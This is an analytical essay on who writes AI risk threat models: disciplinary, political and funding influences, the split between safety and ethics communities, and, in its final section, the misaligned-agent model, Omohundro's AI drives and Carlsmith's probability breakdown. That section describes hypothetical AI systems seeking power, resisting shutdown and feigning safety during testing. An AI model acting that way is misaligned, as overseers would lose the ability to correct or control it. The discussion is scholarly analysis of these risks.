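# Whose ideas shape AI risk scenarios: threat models from different disciplines, politics and regions

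## What a threat model is and how a tradition can be missing from one

A threat model, a term from computer security, is an account of how AI might go badly wrong. Philosophers, machine-learning researchers, political scientists, theologians and government officials have all written them. In some, an AI system works against its makers. In others, a small group uses AI to seize a government, employers stop needing workers, or police arrest the wrong person because software misread a photograph. Companies and governments rely on threat models when they decide what to test and what to forbid, so it matters who writes them, and whether the writers' training, politics and location affect which harms they model and whose ideas they leave out.

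### A development story and a risk story

*Threat Me Right* (Turk et al., 2025) uses a bicycle lock as its everyday example. The owner of a parked bicycle has to think about damage to the frame and cables, and about a stranger who attaches a second lock so that nobody can ride the bicycle away. If hardware shops start to sell a cheap, quiet, battery-powered cutter, a complete threat model explains how thieves get the cutter (batteries improve and the price falls until they can afford one) and how it then leads to a loss (at noon a thief cuts the lock in twenty seconds, and passers-by take the thief for the owner). The owner needs the first part to judge whether to take precautions at all, and the second to choose between buying a thicker lock and keeping the bicycle indoors.

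*The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, a set of slides by the researcher Rohin Shah, divides an AI threat model into a development model and a risk model. The development model describes how people come to build a very powerful system, and the risk model describes how that system leads to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

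Shah complains that familiar accounts have only one of the two parts. The "utility maximiser" is an imagined system that always picks the action scoring highest against a fixed goal, and therefore gathers power and resources and protects its own survival. This risk model suggests remedies, such as building systems that maximise less hard, but it includes no account of why anyone would end up building such a machine. Neural networks that learn by trial and error, or from large amounts of text, are a plausible route to powerful AI, but until somebody explains how they would do harm, nobody knows what to fix. In Shah's own attempt to combine the two parts, networks that train on many tasks acquire general skills. When the world changes, in a pandemic for example, the system adapts and stays effective but no longer does what people want. Even so, Shah judged that the field did not yet have a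 compelling example.

The glossary on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers often publish, repeats Shah's definition but also gives a looser one, a story of how a particular risk plays out. The looser definition is more useful because Shah's covers only existential catastrophes, which excludes harms such as a wrongful arrest or a collapse in wages. Without that restriction, a threat model is a stated account of how a harm comes about: the actors, the steps, and the conditions each step needs. A risk pathway is one chain of causes within a threat model, leading from an AI development to a harm.

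Professional risk modellers also want numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as building a scenario and then estimating the probability and severity of each step. The method descends from a 1975 American study of nuclear reactors, in which engineers broke a catastrophic failure into smaller events and combined their probabilities. This works when people can list the ways a machine may fail, which is much easier for a reactor than for a general-purpose AI system, and it covers only the scenarios that somebody has thought to write down.

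### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019, writers on AI usually sorted its dangers into two groups. In a misuse risk, a person uses AI to do wrong, for instance by faking a video of a politician. In an accident risk, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories cover only the last step in the causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the machine that failed. They proposed a third perspective, which they called structural, to include how a technology changes the incentives and environment in which people act, and how existing incentives shape the technology.

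Their test is to imagine one agent behaving better. If the danger mostly disappears when a malicious user has a change of heart or an engineer takes more care, misuse or accident describes it well. If the danger stays about the same, the cause is structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

Both authors came from political science. Remco Zwetsloot was a doctoral student at Yale, and Allan Dafoe, at Oxford, had studied why liberal states keep the peace with each other and how reputation and honour lead to war. The essay takes its main example from a long-standing puzzle in international relations, why wars happen that no government seems to have wanted. On one prominent reading of 1914, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so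 helped to start a war that many of them entered defensively. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but on this reading they contributed to the war even though nobody misused them and they worked as designed.

The essay's nuclear example shows the same mechanism involving AI. Deterrence requires each nuclear state to be able to strike back after an attack. If AI became good enough at collecting and processing data for one state to track another's missiles, submarines and command systems, the second state would fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack. In a crisis, it would then have a reason to escalate early, even if its aims were purely defensive. War may follow without the use of any AI-controlled weapons. Tests of the tracking software would find no fault, because the harm comes from states reacting sensibly to a situation that the software changed. Structural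 harm can therefore occur without a malfunction or malicious intent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this scenario is.

International relations also gave a reason to be pessimistic about remedies. A legislature or court can change the incentives for everyone in a country at once, but no authority has that power over all countries. A government that worries about accidents with autonomous weapons may therefore still build them because it expects a rival to.

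Structural pressures can also contribute to accidents. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the whole unit. For this reason *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk rather than a separate category of risk. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural. In the comments, one reader disputed that the Uber crash was simply an accident, since the engineers must have realised that they were making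 the car less safe. A lawyer would have started from a finer set of categories, which another comment listed: intent, known side effect, recklessness, negligence and accident.

The three-way division is still in use, with different labels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and warns that the categories overlap. The older split between misuse and accident also remains common, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that it neglects structural risks.

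### Two research communities

The AI safety community is the network of researchers, funders, forums and organisations that grew up around existential risk from AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape human control. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) translated this concern into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from gaming its reward. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, gave the field much of its moral direction. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) describes the field as organised around the danger of extinction. It finds that the field's formal work often borrows from economics, including the assumption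 of perfectly rational agents, and that the field pays little attention to history.

The AI ethics community consists of researchers and advocates who study discrimination, accountability and other harms of systems already in use. It has its roots in applied ethics, critical theory and science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society shape each other. Andrus and colleagues describe inequity as the main danger the community is organised around, and cite an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into racial inequalities in software that informed pretrial detention. When a system does harm, safety researchers tend to suspect a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers are more likely to ask whose objective it was and what past injustice the data perpetuated. Engineers complain that demands for justice can be hard to turn into changes to a model.

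The two groups rarely engage with each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) classed 95.4 percent of 3,555 papers, about half from each field, as disengaged, meaning they mention the other field's concerns at most in passing. A language model sorted the papers and the researchers checked several hundred by hand, so the figure is an estimate. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of collaborations across 6,442 conference papers stayed within one community. Yet about half of the researchers with two or more papers had work that matched keywords from both fields, so individuals work across both fields more often than the collaboration figure suggests.

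Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that a field's boundaries influence what its members read, who counts as an expert and who is included in political discussions. They note that researchers often treat work on bias, privacy and private concentrations of power as marginal to AI safety, though all of it aims to reduce harm from AI. Other gaps are less well measured than the one between these two communities. Both counts cover AI research papers, so neither could have included a papal document or a trade-union report.

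### Three ways to be missing

A tradition is a body of thought with its own concepts, methods and values, such as decision theory, labour politics or Catholic social teaching. Sometimes nobody has written a threat model based on it. A bicycle lock, for example, protects against strangers but not against an abusive partner who has the key. Slupska (2019), in *Safe at Home*, reviewed forty papers on smart home security and found that intimate partner violence was almost entirely absent as a threat. Feminist scholars of international relations had long argued that dividing public from private life keeps such dangers out of politics, and Slupska saw the same thing happening in cybersecurity. Turk et al. add a methodological reason. Standard security checklists have a category for leaked information, which partly covers spying on a partner, but manipulation and harassment don't fit the checklists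 well. Their paper proposes a threat model designed around these harms.

Sociologists call the wider phenomenon "undone science". Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010), in *Undone Science*, apply the phrase to research that social movements consider worth doing but that nobody funds, finishes or notices. They argue that because research costs money and elites set the funding agendas, knowledge tends to follow the assumptions and interests of privileged groups. They stress that this is only a tendency. In one of their cases, a dispute over chlorine chemistry around the Great Lakes, industry and the regulators wanted to assess one chemical at a time. Greenpeace and a joint US-Canadian commission wanted to judge the whole class, because there were too many substances for anyone ever to finish testing. Similarly, programmes that test AI models one at a time may catch a dangerous model, but they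 are poorly suited to dangers that arise when many companies and states react to one another.

In other cases the threat model exists, but the people who fund, test or regulate AI do not use it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out the company's plan for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match skilled people across most mental work. It cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe, gives structural risks their own heading, and lists examples such as entrenched dictatorship and a gradual loss of human control. It then places structural risks out of scope, saying they need political discussion and are unlikely to have a single technical solution. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, also says structural risks are "not a design target" of its risk list, though it does not oppose auditing for them. Jackson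 and colleagues put labour displacement and algorithmic bias out of scope in a footnote.

Each of these choices is defensible, since a paper on technical safety can't cover every harm. But if every organisation with the staff to test for harms leaves out the same ones, nobody tests for those, and no single organisation is to blame. This is a structural problem in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense.

A tradition can also go missing while people keep using its conclusion. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of "superficial co-optation", in which people invoke the other community's concerns as cover without changing their own methods or priorities. They also describe fields rediscovering each other's concepts without citation. Something milder has happened to the structural perspective. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used it to examine any risk, including a car crash. The DeepMind paper defines structural risks as harms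 that no human or AI intends and whose causes build up slowly enough to leave plenty of time, in principle, to respond. That definition makes structure a category for whatever remains after misuse, misalignment and mistakes. The paper does acknowledge that a race between developers can defeat one developer's restraint, but it assigns that problem to governance, which is also out of scope. This omits the political scientists' starting assumption that competent and well-meaning people under competitive pressure will take dangerous risks.

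The remedy depends on why a tradition is missing. Inviting a labour economist to write a threat model does not help if one already exists but no regulator uses it.

### Where an idea came from and whether it is true

The fact that only philosophers worry about a risk doesn't show that it won't happen. Logic textbooks call inferring that a belief is false from where it came from the genetic fallacy. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) explains that if the cat is on the mat, the belief that it is there is true, whether a priest or a convict holds it and whether it came from eyesight or a blow to the head. A belief's origin affects whether it is justified. Someone who learns that a belief came from a magic eight-ball has lost a reason to hold it, but has no new evidence that it is false, because the toy gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. An origin is evidence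 of falsehood only if the source is wrong more often than right, and Klement thinks such sources are rare.

Readers still give an argument's origin too much weight. A 2021 essay on the Blog of the APA, *why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy*, observes that tracing the origin of a cherished belief often makes readers value it less, even though the origin is irrelevant to its truth where independent justification exists. A LessWrong post, *The Genetic Fallacy*, describes a case where origin is useful evidence. People who can't evaluate a chess position themselves trust a computer's move because they know how the program searches. Similarly, few readers of threat models can check every step, so they rely on what they know of the author.

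Readers who learn that an author's training made a threat model's conclusion come naturally should revise their view towards the probability that its steps support by themselves. Klement's eight-ball gives only a yes or no, but a threat model has several steps. If it has five, each 70 percent likely given the steps before it, the whole chain has a probability of about 17 percent. A reader who had put it at 60 percent out of respect for the author should fall back towards 17 percent, not to zero.

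A writer's background has a more direct effect on which harms threat models cover than on whether the models are sound. Suppose that ten threat models are all sound, and that members of one discipline wrote nine of them. A government that prepares for those ten may still be unready for harms that people with other training would have noticed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe drew this conclusion about their own subject, and asked for social scientists and historians to join the engineers and ethicists already working on AI policy. Their nuclear example depends on whether AI can find submarines, which has nothing to do with their training in political science, though that training may well explain why they were the ones to write it down.

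## Who works on AI risk, and what is known about their backgrounds

Nobody keeps a register of the people who work on AI risk, so every figure about their politics, training or location is based on people who answered a questionnaire or published in certain venues. Some of the most detailed figures describe a related but different group.

### Politics, age and location

The most direct survey of these researchers comes from AE Studio, a technology company that does some research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers. About 55 percent called themselves progressive to some degree, and four people called themselves conservative. Most were under 30, and 84 percent were men. They scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion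 on a questionnaire about moral values.

The company found almost all of them by posting on LessWrong, so someone who studies AI risk at a defence ministry or a Catholic university and never reads the forum had little chance of seeing the form. Four people out of 125 is about 3 percent, and allowing only for sampling error, the true share could be as high as about 8 percent. Conservatives are therefore almost certainly rare among alignment researchers who read LessWrong, but the survey can't show how rare they are elsewhere.

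More than 55 percent of respondents agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary, and respondents had expected less agreement from their colleagues. They also doubted that current research covers the range of plausible approaches. AE Studio has an interest in the last finding because it pursues what it calls neglected approaches, but it released the anonymised data.

Effective altruists' surveys of their own movement have far more respondents. The 2024 survey, the most recent with political data, had 2,078. Of these, 70 percent leaned left, 4.5 percent leaned right, 11.9 percent were in the centre and 7.3 percent were libertarian. Three quarters were white and 69 percent were men. About a third lived in the United States, 13.5 percent in Britain and 32 percent elsewhere in Europe. About 7 percent lived in low- and middle-income countries.

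Effective altruists are an imperfect proxy for AI risk researchers. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* lists global health and poverty beside AI risk as respondents' top causes, so many respondents may care more about global health and poverty than about AI. Fewer than one in five named research, on any subject, as their main way of doing good with their career. Many people also study AI risk without calling themselves effective altruists. The survey's organisers don't know the movement's actual composition, and they suspect that less involved members respond less often.

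Both surveys found very few conservatives, but they sampled overlapping communities, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be. Neither covers the AI ethics community.

### How newcomers learn what counts as a risk

The evidence on disciplines is thinner. Much of it comes from a 2024 study by Shazeda Ahmed, a scholar of information studies, and four colleagues at Princeton. They studied what they call the AI safety "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They began by looking at who received money from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed code of conduct for the field, describes the study as an ethnography, meaning that the researchers observed the group's practices instead of counting its members.

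In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed recalled that recruits tended to come from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. Her list did not include law, history, economics or theology. This is one observer's impression, and nobody seems to have made a proper count.

The study covers four places where the AI safety community forms and passes on its ideas: web forums and career advising, forecasting, research, and prize competitions (*The Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Princeton University's notice of a talk by Ahmed). Each can affect what a newcomer regards as a risk.

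Recruits usually encounter the forums and career advisers first. They read the same blogs and the same few books, among them Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. All three authors were philosophers at Oxford. A student who starts there learns about AI as a threat to humanity's whole future before learning about it as a cause of wrongful arrests, and may choose a career on that basis. Forum authors build quickly on one another's posts, without formal peer review. The Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, also restricts who may join. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, applicants must earn the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good alignment work on LessWrong, and a job in alignment is not enough. To join, an economist with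 a new threat model would have to write it in a form that LessWrong readers like.

Forecasters need questions that somebody can later settle, such as whether an AI system will pass a given test by 2030. This favours harms that happen at a identifiable time over gradual ones, such as a slow loss of workers' bargaining power. Forecasters therefore tend to predict when a capability will arrive, which is the development half of a threat model, and leave the risk half to others.

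In their papers, researchers turn fears about AI into tasks. Ahmed describes the usual alignment programme as finding out what human values are, encoding them in a system, and testing whether the system keeps to them. This gives mathematicians and engineers plenty to do, but much less to someone who worries that people disagree about values and that the system's owners will decide which ones it follows.

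Prizes attract people who would never post on a forum, because anyone can enter for the money. But the sponsor writes the question and chooses the judges, so a competition can bring in people with new backgrounds and still have them answer the same question as before.

Ahmed is a critic of the field. In the podcast discussion *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix 2024), Ahmed argued that lawmakers who listen to speculative fears lose time for problems they could solve now. The study also appeared in a special journal issue whose contributors reviewed one another's papers. Its observations could still be right, and the books and forums are easy to check. But inferring closed-mindedness from a shared reading list needs more evidence. Economics students also share textbooks, and that alone doesn't show that economists can't notice new problems.

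### Money

AI safety has fewer sources of funding than most academic fields. American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most organisations turn to private donors, many with ties to effective altruism. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on "navigating transformative AI", including universities and individual researchers. Donors from the same circle pay for much of the training of new researchers.

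People in the field also have close personal ties. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano, who founded that centre, used to work at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. The people Transformer interviewed generally thought that everyone handled such conflicts of interest in good faith.

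Funders also pay to spread the field's ideas. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue that included Ahmed's study, estimated that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits were spending $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. (Longtermists give great moral weight to people who will live in the far future.) In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that philanthropists also pay for journalism fellows in major newsrooms. She adds that roughly a fifth of the people on *TIME* magazine's recent lists of the hundred most influential people in AI come from AI safety. Readers may assume such a list represents expert opinion in general.

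It is harder to show that money changes which harms researchers model. Donors give to people who already share their concerns, so a grantee who writes about extinction might have done so anyway. Some recipients don't share those concerns. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors used FTX money to buy out a semester's teaching and thought of it as just another grant. Ahmed also complained that the community lacks a habit of disclosure, and that some forum users advise one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. Transformer does disclose in the article that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so at least one recipient has felt free to publish an attack on the field's insularity.

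### Who writes papers with whom

If training and funding keep people apart, the separation should show up in who works with whom, so Roytburg and Miller looked at co-authorship. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they selected those that matched any of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They classified authors in the same way, by adding up their papers.

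Their main measure, homophily, is the share of co-author links that join two people from the same camp. The figure people quote, 83.1 percent, covers all links. Among links involving a safety specialist, 73.5 percent go to another safety specialist, and the equivalent for ethics is 68.2 percent. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the camps is counted in each camp's percentage but only once in the total. For every 100 links between the camps, the two smaller percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, and 491 out of 591 is 83.1 percent.

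Under the paper's definition, the three percentages are consistent with each other only if the calculation excludes every link that involves a mixed author. Mixed authors make up 51 percent of the 4,564 people in the network, which includes only those with two or more papers. The 83.1 percent therefore describes only links between specialists.

The other widely quoted result is that 5 percent of papers carry more than 85 percent of the connections between the camps, though the detailed results give this figure for authors, not papers. The researchers traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety specialist and each ethics specialist, and found that the best-connected 5 percent of authors were on 88.1 percent of these chains. When they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the same people, the figure fell only to 86.4 percent. The concentration therefore has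 little to do with a split between safety and ethics, since in most co-author networks a few prolific people connect the rest.

The share of specialist pairs linked through co-authorship is a better sign of separation. Chains of at most five co-authorship links connect 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics specialist, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are assigned at random. The gap is too large to be chance, but it is much less dramatic than the headline figures.

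Sorting papers by keyword also introduces errors. "Autonomous systems" is on the safety list, so a fairness paper that uses the phrase once is classed as mixed, and so is its author. The 51 percent figure may therefore overstate how many people work on both sides. A study of wages or coups that uses neither vocabulary is left out of the sample. Harding and Kirk-Giannini show that researchers disagree about what belongs to AI safety, and a different keyword list would change which papers count as safety research. The analysis also omits forum posts, journals and company reports. Since many safety researchers publish mainly on forums, those who publish at conferences are probably the closest to mainstream academia, and the full divide could be wider than the one measured here.

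### Critics inside the field

Some members of the community have themselves written about what it overlooks. In *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* (2021), a LessWrong post, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that effective altruists and rationalists (the movement around LessWrong) had become biased against thinking about power. He was mainly concerned with cases where several AI systems serve several people or organisations with different aims. He reported that researchers outside the community had been easier to persuade that this mattered.

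Part of the explanation is a deliberate choice. Early on, influential members avoided asking whose values a powerful AI would serve, because they feared the question would push companies and states into a race. Critch quotes Yudkowsky on having to defend a fragile sense of common purpose whenever somebody asked "Friendly to who?" The avoidance then became a habit. One of LessWrong's most cited essays, *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, warns that people "go funny in the head" when they talk about politics. Critch suspected that many readers avoided the subject, although the essay doesn't tell them to, and that the forum came to attract people who dislike politics.

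Mathematical training also influenced early alignment research. Mathematicians learn to start with the simplest case that is still interesting, which for alignment was one AI system with one person to obey. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, built its early research programme on that case. At the time, prominent AI scientists compared fears about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The institute's friends were insisting that the problem existed, and may have defended the simple version for too long.

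Christiano replied that the post conflated studying how conflict and competition could stop everyone from getting what they want with working out how to shift power from one group to another. Christiano roughly estimated that 10 to 20 percent of the community's work dealt with the first, compared with less than 2 percent of the 2020 papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The community did avoid the second, which Christiano thought was often wise because outsiders kept turning discussions of alignment into fights over who should be in charge.

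Critch accepted the comparison with ordinary AI researchers but thought it was the wrong one, because the people who will decide how AI gets used are unusually good at gaining power and the community had to understand them. Critch also believed that a dislike of power struggles had made people in the community reluctant to think about them. Christiano saw no evidence that the dislike had this effect, and the post offers little beyond personal experience, though Christiano's percentages were also guesses.

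Two shorter replies bear on whether background matters. One commenter found the charge surprising, since the paperclip maximiser (an imagined AI that destroys humanity to make more paperclips) is a story about a huge imbalance of power. But in that story the machine holds the power, whereas Critch was worried about people using power against each other. Another researcher agreed that goal-seeking AI and human competition over AI were both unsolved and very important, but worked on the first because "I have nothing intelligent to say about" the second. Political risks needed skills this researcher didn't have, and a community whose members all have the same skills will neglect the same problem.

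Some of this has changed since 2021. LessWrong now hosts work such as *Extreme power concentration*, which maps research directions on how automation could let a few people rule without needing anyone else's cooperation.

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then at existential-risk institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, made a broader criticism of the most influential approach to existential risk, which they called techno-utopian. They argued that it ties the study of human extinction to a moral outlook in which the worst thing about a catastrophe is the loss of a vast, technologically advanced future. In their view, few people hold this outlook, yet it affects which dangers count as existential and which remedies seem worthwhile. They also accused followers of the techno-utopian approach of neglecting methods from established fields of risk assessment, and called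 for more democratic ways of judging risk.

When they released the paper, Cremer and Kemp wrote that they had lost friends and collaborators over it, and that some of the arguments were about whether funders would turn against them. This shows that people feared losing funding, and that fear can be enough to keep a criticism unpublished, even if no funder would have punished it.

### What counts as evidence

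A researcher's training also affects how they look for harm. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about human research, which collects data directly from people through interviews, experiments, fieldwork and other methods. Of the 93, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 studied AI together with its social setting ("sociotechnical" work), 25 worked on governance and 10 on ethical or philosophical questions. The team then interviewed 17 researchers.

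Participants in the survey rated four possible harms, including human extinction, biased decisions and the erosion of people's skills. Researchers from different disciplines largely agreed about how serious each harm was, although governance researchers expected the harms sooner. The groups were small, so the survey could have missed modest differences. Still, the result counts against the idea that engineers and social scientists have very different fears about AI.

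The two groups differed more over methods. For a serious current harm, the study's estimates imply that sociotechnical researchers rated human studies 0.74 points more useful than alternatives such as automated tests, while technical researchers rated them 0.42 points more useful. For an equally serious future harm, the margins shrink to 0.41 and 0.09. This makes sense, because researchers can't interview victims of a harm that hasn't happened. But researchers who think mostly about future catastrophes therefore have little reason to learn these methods, and harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots are hard to detect without them.

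Interviewees also described more ordinary obstacles. One researcher abandoned a $300,000 study of people working with AI after losing a grant, while another said a purely computational paper cost under $1,000. A theorist avoided human studies because colleagues might think she was only there as a woman doing "'woman' research". A doctoral student planned to slip social questions into a thesis that would look like ordinary AI research to a technically minded adviser.

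Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, and 91 percent of participants lived in North America or Europe. Most interviewees already had some experience with human research, so the field as a whole is probably less interested in it than they are. Even in this sample, technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others did.

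### Inside or outside the university

These habits might matter more because many safety researchers work for companies or non-profits and publish their own results online, so they don't have to persuade strangers in other departments.

They have reasons for this. Until recently most academics dismissed alignment as, in the words of the AI professor David Krueger, "very fringe", and the field might hardly exist if researchers had waited for universities to approve of it. Universities can't afford to train the largest models, and their researchers often can't get full access to them. Peer review in computer science is slow and often poor, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviewing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years in fields other than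 frontier AI.

Language researchers complain that newcomers from AI safety, who rarely engage with academic conferences, keep reinventing existing methods. Krueger once asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places. Common answers included not knowing how to write such papers and already working with everyone they wanted to talk to. But people they don't work with may notice risks they have missed.

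*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes turning informal habits, such as sharing ideas on forums, into formal rules. Researchers would have to share their materials publicly and document their tests, so that outsiders could challenge a claim without first earning the researchers' trust. These rules would help outsiders who disagree with a published threat model, but would do much less for people, such as a trade unionist or a bishop, whose own threat model nobody in the field has written down.

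Universities don't reliably accept such people either. Metcalf and Jenna Burrell, who edited the journal issue that included Ahmed's study, told Hendrix that several of its papers had been hard to get published. Reviewers at computing venues, including interdisciplinary ones, had objected that the papers were too negative about the community, or had in effect told the authors not to discuss power explicitly. Critch met much the same resistance on LessWrong, which has no reviewers.

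## The misaligned agent: a threat model from decision theory and philosophy

The first threat model that newcomers to AI safety usually encounter, in *Superintelligence* and the forum posts around it, is agentic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its makers in pursuit of goals they did not intend. Philosophers and computer scientists developed it mostly before chatbots could hold a sensible conversation, and they took its central mechanism from rational choice theory.

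### Why different goals favour the same means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a system with a harmless goal may still do harm. He expected advanced systems to behave roughly like the rational people in economic models, as utility maximisers with a utility function that scores the possible outcomes. He concluded that such a system would have several "drives" without a programmer having to put them in. It would protect its utility function from modification, keep itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

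Later writers called this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different final goals favour the same means. A system that designs medicines and a system that trades shares can both do more with extra computing power, and neither can achieve anything once somebody switches it off. Suppose that switching a system off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets it choose any of nine others. If its goals rank the ten outcomes at random, its favourite will be among the nine in 90 percent of cases, so it will usually prefer to stay on. Money and influence also give a system more options. Extra options can't make the best available outcome worse, though the effort or risk of getting them might.

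LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions two exceptions: a system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and a weak system that destroys itself to make way for a stronger one with the same goals. The 90 percent figure also depends on the ranking being random, and much of the later criticism is about that assumption.

Instrumental convergence leaves open why a very intelligent machine wouldn't realise that it was doing wrong. Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that people make mistakes when they imagine that a machine's motives are like their own. Bostrom's version of this point, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) retells a version of his best-known illustration, in which a powerful AI has the modest goal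 of making exactly one million paperclips. It makes them, but can never be completely sure of its count, so it converts the solar system into equipment for counting paperclips more accurately.

The orthogonality thesis covers only what is possible in principle. Intelligence and decent goals might still go together in practice, so the thesis can't show that dangerous goals are likely. Showing that requires an explanation of how people would come to build and release a system with such goals, which is the development half that Shah found missing from the utility maximiser.

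### Carlsmith's six premises

Much of that half comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith broke the argument into premises that people could dispute one at a time, and tried not to rely on the idea of a utility maximiser.

His argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could do with power over people. None of this requires consciousness. Every premise has a deadline of 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

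| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
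| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent. The third premise is the argument's central technical claim. Machine learning engineers search for a system that scores well on some measure of behaviour, without directly choosing or fully understanding its goals. But Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before release, unless a system was actively pretending to be safe. Training hard against visible power-seeking might also help a lot.

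The fourth premise requires people to have failed to act on many smaller accidents. Carlsmith thought this fairly likely because some developers would be reckless and put pressure on the rest. He was less sure about the fifth, since a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and a world that had suffered that much damage could still organize an effective response.

These numbers are personal judgments, and Carlsmith asked readers not to rely on them too heavily. With the lowest and highest figures he found plausible, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He also worried that, because people are generally reluctant to call anything very probable, splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the overall probability. As a check, he compressed the six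 premises into three and again got about 5 percent, though by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. He gave only the new total, so it isn't clear which premises he had become more confident about. Setting the first premise to 100 percent would raise his original estimate to about 8 percent, and setting the first two to 100 percent would raise it to just under 10.

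By late 2026 those two premises look close to settled. Companies compete to sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes one Anthropic model, Mythos, as having the hacking ability of a nation state. Someone who accepts all of Carlsmith's other numbers should therefore now put the risk at about 10 percent, and perhaps higher, because his 40 percent for the third premise allowed for up to fifty years of progress on the problem. The remaining disagreement is mostly about premises three to five.

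### What the total leaves out

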